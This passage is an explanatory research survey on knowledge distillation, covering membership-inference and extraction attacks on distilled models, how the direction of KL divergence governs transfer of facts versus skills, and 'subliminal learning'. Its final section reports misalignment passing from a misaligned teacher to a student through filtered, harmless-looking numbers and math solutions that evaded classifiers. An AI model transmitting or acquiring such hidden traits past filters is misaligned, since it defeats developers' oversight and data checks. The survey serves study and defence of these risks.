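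A student generally needs exact logits on d independent inputs to recover a linear teacher with d weights, so if it sees a share ρ of the teacher's n records, ρn must be at least d. A classic result by Thomas Cover shows that a linear teacher can perfectly memorize random labels only while n is below about 2d. The student must therefore see at least about half the records to recover all the memorized labels.

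Behrens and Zdeborová tested this on models with 1,600 weights, showing each student 80% of the records. In theory, the dataset needs 2,000 records so that the student sees 1,600, one for each weight. Students passed 99% accuracy on the held-out labels when the dataset had about 2,000 records. With fewer records, they couldn't solve for the weights but still often did better than chance.

### How far this applies to language models

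Behrens and Zdeborová ran the test closest to a real language model, using GPT-2. They made 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, gave each sequence one of 1,000 labels at random, and trained a GPT-2 teacher to memorize the labels. They then trained students of the same size on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences got 21%, 52% and 65% of the labels right for the sequences they had not seen, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

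This result shows that arbitrary facts can pass indirectly between language models, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The students received the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 labels at a temperature of 20, and had the same design and size as the teacher. The data contained only random facts of one kind. Large language models are also not linear, so their weights can't be found by solving a simple set of equations. Behrens and Zdeborová say it is unclear whether their thresholds hold for deeper networks.

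Common shortcuts may reduce this leak. Developers often keep only the teacher's few highest probabilities for each token, because the full set is large. When Behrens and Zdeborová deleted the smallest probabilities in a smaller network, students recovered far fewer held-out labels. In a case where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher, deleting even one of the 100 probabilities made the match much worse. Students trained only on a teacher's text receive no probabilities, so they cannot learn held-out information this way.

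It is less clear how much a small student protects the teacher's training data. Behrens and Zdeborová fixed the teacher at 500 hidden neurons and varied the student from 100 to 2,000. In the conditions where students recovered only some of the labels, smaller students did at least as well as larger ones. But real students can be much smaller relative to their teachers. Borkar and colleagues mention a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled into one with 1.5 billion parameters, which is about 450 times smaller and too small to copy the whole teacher.

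### Membership inference on distilled language models

Zhang and colleagues tested the indirect route with ordinary text. They took 11,000 instructions with answers written by employees of the software company Databricks, gave one half to the teachers and the other to the students, and checked that the halves had no duplicates. They then distilled three teachers with six methods and ran seven membership attacks on the resulting models.

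They mainly report AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. If a member is a record from the teacher's data, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Suppose three members score 9, 7 and 4, and three non-members score 8, 3 and 2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

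The table gives the AUC for students of a 2.7-billion-parameter teacher from the OPT family. The attack compares how well the student predicts a record with how well the teacher predicted it before it was trained on the private data. This comparison keeps the attack from classifying a record as part of the private data just because its text is easy to predict.

| Distillation method | Text the student trains on | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.3 billion | 0.1 billion |
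|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, forward KL | Existing answers | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Hard | Teacher's answers | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| ImitKD, forward KL | Student's own answers | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| GKD, mix of forward and reverse KL | Existing answers | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| MiniLLM, reverse KL | Existing and student's own answers | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| DistiLLM, modified reverse KL | Existing and student's own answers | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

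A student that received nothing from the private half should score about 0.5, so the larger students clearly leaked. The smallest students leaked less but were also less useful. The 0.1-billion-parameter students kept 83% of the teacher's performance, compared with 98% for the 1.3-billion-parameter ones. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the measure of the gap between teacher and student, forward KL leaked most and reverse KL least. Training on more text generated by the student increased the leak, perhaps because some of that text resembles private text the teacher learned well.

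An attack with an AUC of 0.83 may still identify few records with confidence. Averaged over all the attacks, methods and OPT students, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members caught only about 1.8% of members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, about 65% of the flagged records would be members. The same attacks on the OPT teacher caught 37% of members on average, so distillation removed most of the confident detections. The teacher was an easy target because it had trained heavily on a few thousand examples, and the attack used in the table had an AUC of 0.98 against it.

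### Why membership and extraction find different records

Zhang and colleagues also gave each student the start of a private record and counted how many of the next 32 tokens it reproduced. For 11.35% of the samples, the student and the teacher reproduced the same number of tokens. Their introduction describes this as the students memorizing 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorized, but the matching number could be a few tokens or all 32, so the figure isn't a rate of complete copying. It also doesn't show how many of the tokens the student could have guessed, because there was no baseline model.

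The riskiest tasks differed between the two kinds of attack. Membership inference worked best on creative writing, brainstorming and general questions, with AUCs close to 0.9. It worked worst on classification, summarization and closed questions (those whose answer is in a supplied passage), with AUCs below 0.6. But students reproduced the most text on classification and closed questions.

The likely reason is how predictable the answers are. If the task is to classify a list of animals as mammals or reptiles, almost any capable student will produce the expected answer. The extraction test counts this as memorization, but the student would do equally well on a record the teacher never saw, so a membership attack has no difference to detect. A short story, by contrast, can continue in many ways, so a student will rarely reproduce 32 tokens of one exactly. But if the student assigns a particular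 story even a slightly higher probability than expected, the teacher's training data is a plausible cause.

Extraction therefore tends to find predictable text, which also made up most of what Borkar's students reproduced. Membership inference is better at finding unusual records, so a developer who tests only for extraction could conclude that a student is safe when the most distinctive records in the teacher's data are still detectable.

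### When the teacher sees an answer that the student doesn't

Some newer forms of on-policy distillation give the teacher information that the student doesn't see, such as a reference answer. The student attempts a question, and the teacher uses this information to grade each token. A hospital could use this method to train a student with a teacher that sees doctors' confidential notes, while the student sees only the case descriptions.

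*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker who has a question and its reference answer can tell if they were used in training. The usual attack checks how well the student predicts the reference answer. On one mathematics model, this attack had an AUC of only 0.516, where 0.5 is chance, because the student had never trained to produce that answer. The paper's alternative has the student write eight new responses, then compares the student's probability for each token with the highest probability given by any of eight reference models trained without that question and answer.

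The student assigned a higher probability than every reference model to only about 7% of the tokens. Among the tokens with the widest margins, about 83% came from records used in training. Lu and colleagues gave these tokens the most weight and reached an average AUC of 0.875 across 15 models for mathematics, medicine and programming. The best earlier attack on each model averaged 0.614. When the researchers applied earlier attacks to the student's new responses as well, the strongest averaged 0.826, so most of the improvement came from examining what the student writes.

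However, the student did see the questions, so part of the signal may come from them. The result shows that an attacker can detect that a record was used, but it doesn't show that they can recover the confidential answer.

### When developers share only generated text

A developer can also keep the teacher and its probabilities private and release only text the teacher has written. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) measured how much that text reveals. They used canaries, artificial records that researchers insert into training data to see whether an attack can find them. Because the researchers choose which canaries to insert, they know which of the attacker's answers are right.

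They prepared 1,000 canaries, inserted about half of them 12 times each into a set of film reviews or news articles, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result. The model then wrote as many new reviews or articles as there had been in the original set. The attacker saw only this new text and counted how often each word followed another. The estimated probability that word b follows word a was

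P(b | a) = (C(ab) + 1) / (C(a) + V)

where C counts appearances in the generated text and V is the number of different words. Suppose a appears 2,000 times and V is 10,000. If b follows a five times, the probability is 6/12,000. If it does so twice, the probability is 3/12,000. A difference of three appearances thus doubles the estimate, and such differences add up over a canary of 50 words. The attacker compared the canary's total probability with the average from four similar models whose training data was known.

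The AUC was 0.74 when the canaries were ordinary reviews and 0.68 when they were ordinary news articles. An attacker with access to the model scored between 0.91 and 0.999. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as easy to detect from the text as from the model.

The generated reviews rarely contained long passages copied from the canaries. On average, about five of a canary's four-word sequences appeared in the reviews if the model had trained on it, and about four if it hadn't. Eight-word sequences almost never appeared. A filter that looks for copied passages would therefore miss most of the evidence. In the most easily detected case, the generated text repeated the odd phrase "Embed from Getty Images Embed from Getty Images", but the longest match still covered only 52 of the canary's 296 characters.

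Meeus and colleagues found that the strangest canaries were the easiest to detect with access to the model but the hardest to detect from the text it generated. They measured strangeness by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a sequence low probability. A model has to store a string of random words almost individually, so an attacker who tests the model on that string sees a clear response. But when asked for a positive film review, the model starts with the words that reviews usually start with, and it almost never reaches a context in which it would continue the random string. As perplexity rose, the AUC of the attack on the text fell toward 0.5.

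Canaries leaked more when they had an ordinary beginning and a strange ending. In the film reviews, the AUC was 0.76 when the first 30 of a canary's 50 words came from a real review and 0.67 when none did. The model can reach such a record by writing normally and then drift toward the memorized ending. Many private records have this form, such as a complaint that opens with a standard phrase and ends with an account number.

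Meeus and colleagues attacked the generated text itself, not a student trained on it. By the data processing inequality, a student that got all its information about the records from this text could reveal no more than the text does. This limit applies only to the text the developer releases. The word-counting attack was more accurate when it had more generated text, and an outsider who can write their own prompts may get the model to produce text that ordinary requests would not.

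### Why a higher temperature can reduce copying but increase leakage

Research on distillation temperature seems to support contradictory advice. Borkar and colleagues found that raising the temperature made students repeat less text word for word, but Jagielski and colleagues found that it made membership easier to infer. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 4 roughly quadrupled the share of members they could detect with one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, while the student's accuracy hardly changed. Behrens and Zdeborová also found that students recovered more held-out memories at high temperatures.

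The results are compatible because copying and indirect leakage depend on different parts of the teacher's answer. To recite a passage, a student has to rank the right token first at every step. Indirect leakage depends more on the small probabilities the teacher gives to the other tokens, and a higher temperature increases these.

Suppose a teacher that can answer only "car" or "bird" is given a picture of a red car. Its logit for "car" is 8, and its logit for "bird" is 2 if it trained on the parrot and 1 if it didn't. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "bird" is about 0.0025 with the parrot and 0.0009 without it, a difference of only 0.0016 that a student could easily fail to learn. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are about 0.18 and 0.15, so the difference is roughly 20 times larger and affects training much more. The higher temperature also lowers the probability of "car"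 from above 0.99 to about 0.82 with the parrot, so the student is trained to be less certain of the top answer.

The reduction in copying depends on the student not matching its teacher exactly. Training it to match the teacher uses some of its limited capacity on the less likely options instead of on the exact words. Neither Borkar nor Jagielski measured both kinds of leakage in the same student, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

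Another of Jagielski's experiments also links uncertain answers to leakage, without changing the temperature. The researchers distilled the CIFAR-10 teacher using pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection with none of the same categories. The teacher spread its probabilities more widely on these unfamiliar pictures, and its training data leaked more. Among the new pictures, those with the least certain answers leaked the most. The student's accuracy fell from about 88% to 85%, so the extra leakage didn't come from a better student.

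The pattern stops at extremely high temperatures, where all the probabilities become nearly equal and the student learns little. This may explain why an earlier study by Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr, which used temperatures up to 10, found that high temperatures reduced leakage. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that leakage fell because the students in that study lost accuracy.

A developer therefore can't choose a temperature that reduces both risks. A high temperature is better for a student that trains on the sensitive text itself, where copying is the main concern, and a low one is better for a student that never sees it. Neither setting protects the teacher's stored probabilities if they leak, because anyone who knows the temperature can reverse the softening.

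## Which distillation methods pass on facts and which pass on skills

When a developer distills with a teacher's probabilities, the direction of the KL divergence partly determines whether the student learns facts. In experiments so far, reverse KL, the usual choice in on-policy distillation, has passed on multi-step skills well but few facts that were new to the student. Forward KL has passed on both skills and facts when the teacher gave the facts high probability. Training on the teacher's text works like forward KL and is the only method available to most people outside the company that owns the teacher.

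### Why reverse KL barely teaches an unknown fact

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.95, while the student, which hasn't learned the fact, gives it 0.001. Training moves each answer's logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as the logit rises. A large negative gradient therefore makes an answer much more likely, while a gradient near zero hardly changes its probability.

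He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, derive the gradient for both directions. Let q be the teacher's probabilities, p the student's and zⱼ the student's logit for answer j. At a temperature of 1,

forward KL: ∂KL(q ‖ p) / ∂zⱼ = pⱼ − qⱼ

reverse KL: ∂KL(p ‖ q) / ∂zⱼ = pⱼ × [log(pⱼ / qⱼ) − KL(p ‖ q)]

For the right answer, the forward gradient is 0.001 − 0.95, or about −0.95. In the reverse formula, the logarithm is −6.86 and the divergence is 2.98, so the gradient is 0.001 × (−9.84), or about −0.01. The number in brackets is large because the two models disagree strongly, but it is multiplied by the student's tiny probability. Reverse KL therefore pushes the student toward the right answer nearly 100 times more weakly than forward KL does.

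On-policy distillation usually grades only the tokens the student picks, as Li, Zuo and colleagues explain in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). In this example, the student would pick the right answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so training would almost never use the high probability the teacher assigns to it.

Reverse KL works well when the student already gives the right answer a moderate probability. If that probability starts at 0.3 instead of 0.001, the reverse gradient is −0.80 and the forward gradient is −0.65. This suits many skills, because a student can often carry out each step of a procedure and only has to learn which step comes next. Li and colleagues found that in successful runs, the tokens that both models ranked highly held 97% to 99% of the probability, and training on those shared tokens alone worked as well as training on the student's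 full list of top tokens.

### A test that separates facts from skills

A higher score on an ordinary benchmark can come from new facts, better reasoning or both. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses an artificial task to separate the two. The facts are 25 lookup tables filled with random digits, which a model has to memorize because no rule connects the entries. Each table gives one output digit for every pair of input digits. To answer a question, the model applies a table to two four-digit numbers, one position at a time. In one example, table 3 turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025.

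The skill was combining several lookups in the right order. In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before. In a branching tree, the model might combine a with b, then c with d, and then the two results, so it has to return to the first result after computing the second. The chains and trees in the tests each had seven steps and used the same tables, so a model that can solve chains needs no new facts to solve trees.

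Tang and Yang trained a student on 20 of the tables and on chains. They then trained three copies of it as teachers, one on the other five tables, one on trees and one on both. An unchanged copy served as a control teacher. Finally, they distilled each teacher into the original student with on-policy reverse KL. They repeated the experiment with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families.

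On average, students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees with shapes that neither they nor their teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students of the control teacher. Students of the table teacher correctly answered 13.1% of questions about the five new tables, compared with 0.03% for the control. When every step of a chain needed a new table, they got 0.5% right. Extra attempts helped little, as students given 32 tries per question found the right answer for 88.1% of the trees but only 15.7% of the new-table questions.

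However, this scoring misses partial learning, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. In one of Tang and Yang's examples, the student wrote 0135 where the table gives 8135. The Qwen3-4B student answered 10.95% of the questions correctly. If its errors at the four positions were independent, it would have gotten about 58% of the digits right, compared with 10% by guessing. Reverse KL therefore seems to have passed on much of the tables, though not enough for reliable answers. A secret that is useful even in part, such as an address, might be less well protected than it appears from the 13.1%.

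### Changing the objective restores the facts

On-policy distillation with reverse KL differs from older soft distillation in two ways: the student writes the text, and the divergence runs in the other direction. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats these as separate choices, which gives four possible methods. Tang and Yang tested all four on two of their models.

Fact transfer depended mainly on the direction of KL. When students trained on their own text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 10.95% to 54.10% for Qwen3-4B and from 32.95% to 94.10% for Gemma-2-2B. Forward KL on the teacher's text gave almost the same accuracy, at 54.05% and 93.00%. For the trees, the source of the text mattered more than the direction of KL. Students that trained on their own text gave higher probability to correct worked solutions in every comparison and had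 higher accuracy in three of four.

Tang and Yang also tried three objectives that combine the two directions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, always with text written by the student. Scores for new tables come from students of the table teacher, and scores for trees from students of the tree teacher.

| Training objective | New tables | Unseen trees |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.1% | 1.8% |
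| Reverse KL | 10.9% | 76.8% |
| Forward KL | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with their average | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| EOPD, which adds forward KL where the teacher is uncertain | 13.7% | 78.7% |
| ToDi, which weights the two directions separately for each token | 64.3% | 86.4% |

Forward and reverse KL transferred the skill equally well, so a developer could use reverse KL to keep facts out of the student with little loss of skill. But ToDi transferred both facts and skills best, so there is no fixed trade-off between them. EOPD probably transferred few facts because the teacher had memorized the tables almost perfectly. The teacher was rarely uncertain about an entry, so EOPD seldom applied forward KL to the entries.

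The two kinds of learning also changed different parts of the network. In Qwen3-4B, learning the tables changed the last layers most, while learning the trees mainly changed early and middle layers. Tang and Yang report that the two sets of weight changes point in almost unrelated directions. This is weaker evidence of separate storage, because the same is usually true of any two unrelated changes to millions of weights.

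The researchers then turned to natural questions, training a Qwen3-4B teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026. The teacher answered 84.6% of them correctly. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL on the same questions, the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised the student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%.

These results agree with those from the artificial task but are less conclusive. The gain in mathematics was 13 problems, and a student of the facts teacher solved four more than before without any mathematics training. Tang and Yang report no forward-KL run on the natural questions, so they haven't shown that the direction of KL caused the failure there. They also used a single random seed, and every teacher was the same size as its student and started from the student's weights, whereas companies usually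 distill large teachers.

It is also unclear how much of a reasoning gain comes from the teacher. Tang and Yang cite work by Yi Ding and Ruqi Zhang, who matched the gains of on-policy distillation without a teacher by suppressing tokens to which the student gave low probability. In such cases, training may only make existing abilities more reliable. The tree problems are better evidence of a new skill, because the original Qwen3-4B student solved under 2% of them even with 32 attempts.

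### When forward KL slows factual recall

He and colleagues found that forward KL can also limit the transfer of facts, depending on when a developer uses it. They compared pre-training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, with mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Their students had one billion parameters. For the pre-training test, they trained from random weights on 100 billion tokens. For the mid-training test, they started from a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more from the same mix of sources.

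In pre-training, a moderate amount of forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall compared with ordinary training. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but every version of it led to worse factual recall than ordinary training. The same pattern appeared in a second model family, SmolLM2.

The table gives average scores for mid-training with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The forward and reverse KL students trained half on the teacher's probabilities and half on the text itself.

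| Training | Reasoning | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 10.5% | 27.2% |
| Ordinary training | 26.1% | 30.3% |
| Forward KL | 36.1% | 29.0% |
| Reverse KL | 38.8% | 28.5% |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7% | 29.3% |

Distillation slowed the learning of facts. Recall rose by 3.1 points with ordinary training, 1.8 with forward KL and 1.4 with reverse KL. These differences are small compared with those in reasoning.

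He et al. attribute the results to the teacher's entropy, which is low when the teacher concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Teachers had lower entropy on mathematics and instructions than on web pages and encyclopedia articles. Where their entropy was low, their top choice was also more often the actual next token.

The researchers then sorted factual questions into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of ordinary pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% in the highest. So when mid-training begins, the student has already learned most of the easy facts, and the teacher gives little help with the rest.

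The forward-KL formula shows why. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of only 0.05 and the student gives it 0.001. The gradient is then about −0.05, compared with about −1 for ordinary training on text that contains the answer. If the student has already reached 0.2, the gradient is +0.15, so matching the teacher lowers the student's probability of the right answer. In the researchers' measurements, the push toward the hardest facts fell to about half that of ordinary training. Half of the loss still came from the text, so the teacher contributed almost nothing to that push.

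This doesn't contradict Tang and Yang, whose teachers knew the tables almost perfectly and who compared forward KL with reverse KL. In He's study, the teachers were often unsure, and the comparison was with text that stated the fact outright. Together, the studies suggest that forward KL passes on the facts to which the teacher gives high probability. A teacher also gives high probability to text it has memorized word for word, so forward KL is especially likely to pass on this text, which is the material most likely to cause trouble.

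In Switch Distillation, which He and colleagues propose, the student learns from the teacher only on the 20% of tokens in each batch where the teacher's entropy is lowest, using reverse KL. It learns the other 80% from the text. Its reasoning scores were well above those of every other method, and its recall came within a point of ordinary training. After the usual instruction training, the student was ahead on recall too, with 28.2% against 27.5%.

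The method is meant to preserve facts, which could be a drawback for privacy. Names, dates and numbers in running text are often hard to predict, so many would be among the 80% of tokens that the student learns directly from the text. Borkar et al. found that training directly on text led to more word-for-word memorization than soft distillation did. He et al. didn't measure such memorization, so the risk is an inference from the two studies.

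### On-policy distillation that did teach facts

Other experiments show that a student can learn facts from text it writes itself. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contained a Wikipedia article about a 2025 natural disaster and the answer to a question about it. The student saw only the question, wrote a response, and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token.

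The original model couldn't answer any of the questions, because the disasters happened after its training data ended. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of them with every detail right, compared with 80% after ordinary training on the same questions and answers. It also correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, compared with 80% after ordinary training. The self-distilled model had learned facts it could use in new contexts.

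Shenfeld and colleagues present their method in terms of reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that forward KL teaches facts even when the student writes the text. The teacher also had the answer in its prompt, so it could give the right tokens high probability. When the teacher's prompt contained only the article, the student's score fell to 75%.

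The student sometimes also inherited the useless habit of beginning answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", though its prompt included no such text. The researchers suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the training loss.

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, give more reason to doubt that the direction of KL always matters. They trained two models more than 1,200 times on five tasks, varying the direction of KL, the source of the text and how quickly the teacher's weights followed the student's. The direction of KL mattered least of the three. The models learned slightly more with forward KL, and whether it also damaged older abilities depended on the model.

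But their tasks, which included chemistry questions, using software tools and arithmetic in base 9, mostly tested rules and skills. A rule applies to every example, so many small updates toward it can add up. An arbitrary fact may appear in only a few examples, so the size of each update could matter more. The direction of the KL divergence may therefore matter for learning a phone number even though it hardly matters for learning arithmetic.

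Li and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher has new knowledge to offer. This may not contradict Tang and Yang, because Li and colleagues tested mathematics and by new knowledge they mean abilities that a teacher gained from further training. In their experiments, larger teachers from the same training process as the student helped little, while teachers with additional reinforcement learning helped much more.

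Distillation can also make a student lose skills. In one experiment, a model that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics fell back almost exactly to its old level when it was distilled from the version that existed before that training. A larger teacher of the older type had the same effect, even though it scored slightly higher than the student.

### Imitation models in 2023

An early study of hard distillation found that students copied a teacher's manner much more readily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, taken mainly from conversations that users had posted online. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

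But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17% before this training to 10% after it. Meanwhile, its style moved much closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, so the students sounded more reliable than they were.

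The result changed when the researchers matched the training text to the test. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17% to 22% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20% to 27%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The training questions were not the test questions, so some of this gain may have come from practice at giving short answers.

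Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation was a poor substitute for a better base model. They worked with 2023 models and roughly 1,000 times less text than pre-training uses, so their scores are weak evidence of what distillation can achieve now. The difference between broad and targeted text still matters, because a student can't learn a fact from its teacher's answers unless those answers contain it.

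### How much control the objective gives

A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can use on-policy reverse KL to teach skills while passing on fewer new facts. Other measurements support this, including the lower membership leakage that Zhang and colleagues found with reverse KL. But the method also passes on fewer of the harmless facts that a useful model needs, and it doesn't prevent leakage of facts the student has already partly learned. If a student has seen a phone number and gives the next digit a probability of 0.3, reverse KL with a confident teacher pushes that probability up more strongly than forward KL would.

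The order of training stages matters too. A student that learned private facts through forward KL in pre-training may keep them even if a later stage uses reverse KL. None of the studies in this section tracked specific facts through a full series of stages.

None of these studies tested sensitive facts in large production models, which is the largest gap in the evidence. They used random digits, public events, general knowledge and school-style problems, and trained models with at most 14 billion parameters. A home address that appears on three web pages may transfer differently from a table entry that a teacher model was trained on thousands of times. Until someone tests this, developers can't treat reverse KL as a privacy safeguard. Skills transfer easily with either forward or reverse KL, so dangerous capabilities that depend more on method than on secret facts may transfer with both.

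Outsiders usually cannot choose the objective, because they can train only on the teacher's text. Zuin and colleagues show that training on text is a special case of forward KL in which the target gives the written token a probability of 1. In the example with two answers, a teacher that samples from its own probabilities writes the right answer 95% of the time, which gives the student a gradient of −0.999. The other 5% of the time, the gradient is +0.001. The average is −0.949, exactly the forward-KL gradient.

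A teacher that always writes its most probable token pushes the student even harder toward certainty, including where the teacher is unsure. One of He's experiments suggests that this favors facts. Replacing the teacher's probabilities in Switch Distillation with its single top choice raised factual recall by 1.3 points and lowered reasoning by 6.4. Borkar's hard-distilled student likewise inherited more of its teacher's memorized passages than the soft-distilled one.

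The owner of a closed model can't rely on the training objective to keep facts from a student model that an outsider trains on the closed model's replies. The facts the student learns depend on what the outsider asks and what the closed model writes in reply, and the owner controls only the replies.

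## Hidden traits and associations that survive filtering

A developer can filter a teacher's text before training a student on it. Filtering suits a memorized fact such as a phone number, because a passage either contains the number or doesn't. It suits statistical associations, such as a tendency to pick answer C in multiple-choice tests, and behavioral traits, such as a preference or a willingness to deceive, less well. Since 2025, researchers have shown that traits can pass to a student through text that never mentions them, and that deleting the relevant examples often doesn't prevent the transfer.

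### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, which left only numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Asked for its favorite animal, this student named owls much more often than the original model did. It also named them more often than a student trained on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the change. They called the effect subliminal learning. They also found it for other animals and for trees, and when the training data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

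In a later replication, Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) trained a student model on 10,000 number sequences from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had told to love wolves. In the best of their standard settings, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait, misalignment. Training on insecure computer code had made one teacher give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This teacher wrote solutions to math problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless-looking reasoning. A student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers didn't. Misalignment also transferred through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations,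 such as 666.

The evidence suggests that the traits did not spread through content the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable sign of the traits when they had AI models classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether the trait appeared, and read many examples themselves. Stronger evidence comes from changing the student. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, although an overlooked reference to owls should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, therefore limits its claim to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

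### Why one small training step carries the trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the role of the base model. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how a model's outputs on some input respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step, with learning rate η, to reduce half the squared difference, its own parameters change by

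Δₛ = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · Δₛ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student either moves in the teacher's direction or doesn't move along it at all. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If one training step made the teacher favor owls more, the student's step also makes it favor owls slightly more.

A toy model shows why the starting point matters. It multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results. The teacher and student both start with weights of 1 and 1, so both give 3 for the input (2, 1), which stands for a question about owls. Training on that question changes the teacher's weights to 1.2 and 1.1, which raises its answer to 3.5. The student trains only on an unrelated input, (1, 0), for which the teacher gives 1.2 and the student 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's first weight rises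 to 1.1. Its answer to the owl question rises from 3 to 3.2, although it never trained on that question.

A student with starting weights of 2 and −1 would also answer 3 at first. But it would give 2 for the unrelated input, so the same training would lower its first weight to 1.6. Its owl answer would then fall to 2.2, farther from the teacher's.

The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that the student keeps following the teacher once the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. They trained the teacher on the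 ten digit outputs, then trained the student only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student saw no digits during training, it recognized 55% of them on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, they compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two agreed slightly on 78% of the steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers removed the shared part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. The small overlap therefore caused the learning in this network. Li, Ying and colleagues traced it to the layers that the two sets of outputs share in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). They also found that students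 learned more when they had more spare outputs, and more from random noise than from real images.

### Steering vectors and the signal in the numbers

The theorem doesn't explain why a model picks up a liking for cats but not for giraffes. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) offers an answer. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model toward a topic or attitude. For each trait, the researchers computed a steering vector by averaging the model's activations under an instruction such as "You love cats" and subtracting the average under a neutral instruction.

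They then steered the teacher with the vector instead of the instruction, and the numbers it wrote passed the preference on to the student. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector's direction from the teacher's activations, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Training also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behavior.

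Across 16 animals, students tended to learn a preference better when its vector had a larger effect on the original model's stated preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had any effect. Students learned even random vectors, but these produced no recognizable trait. A vector's effect on number sequences depends on the model, which may explain why transfer between models is difficult. Blank and colleagues don't claim that their account is complete, since adding the student's vector to the original model didn't reproduce the whole preference.

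In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues consider subliminal learning expected in soft distillation and surprising only in hard distillation. They traced much of the effect to "divergence tokens", the occasional positions in the number sequences where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

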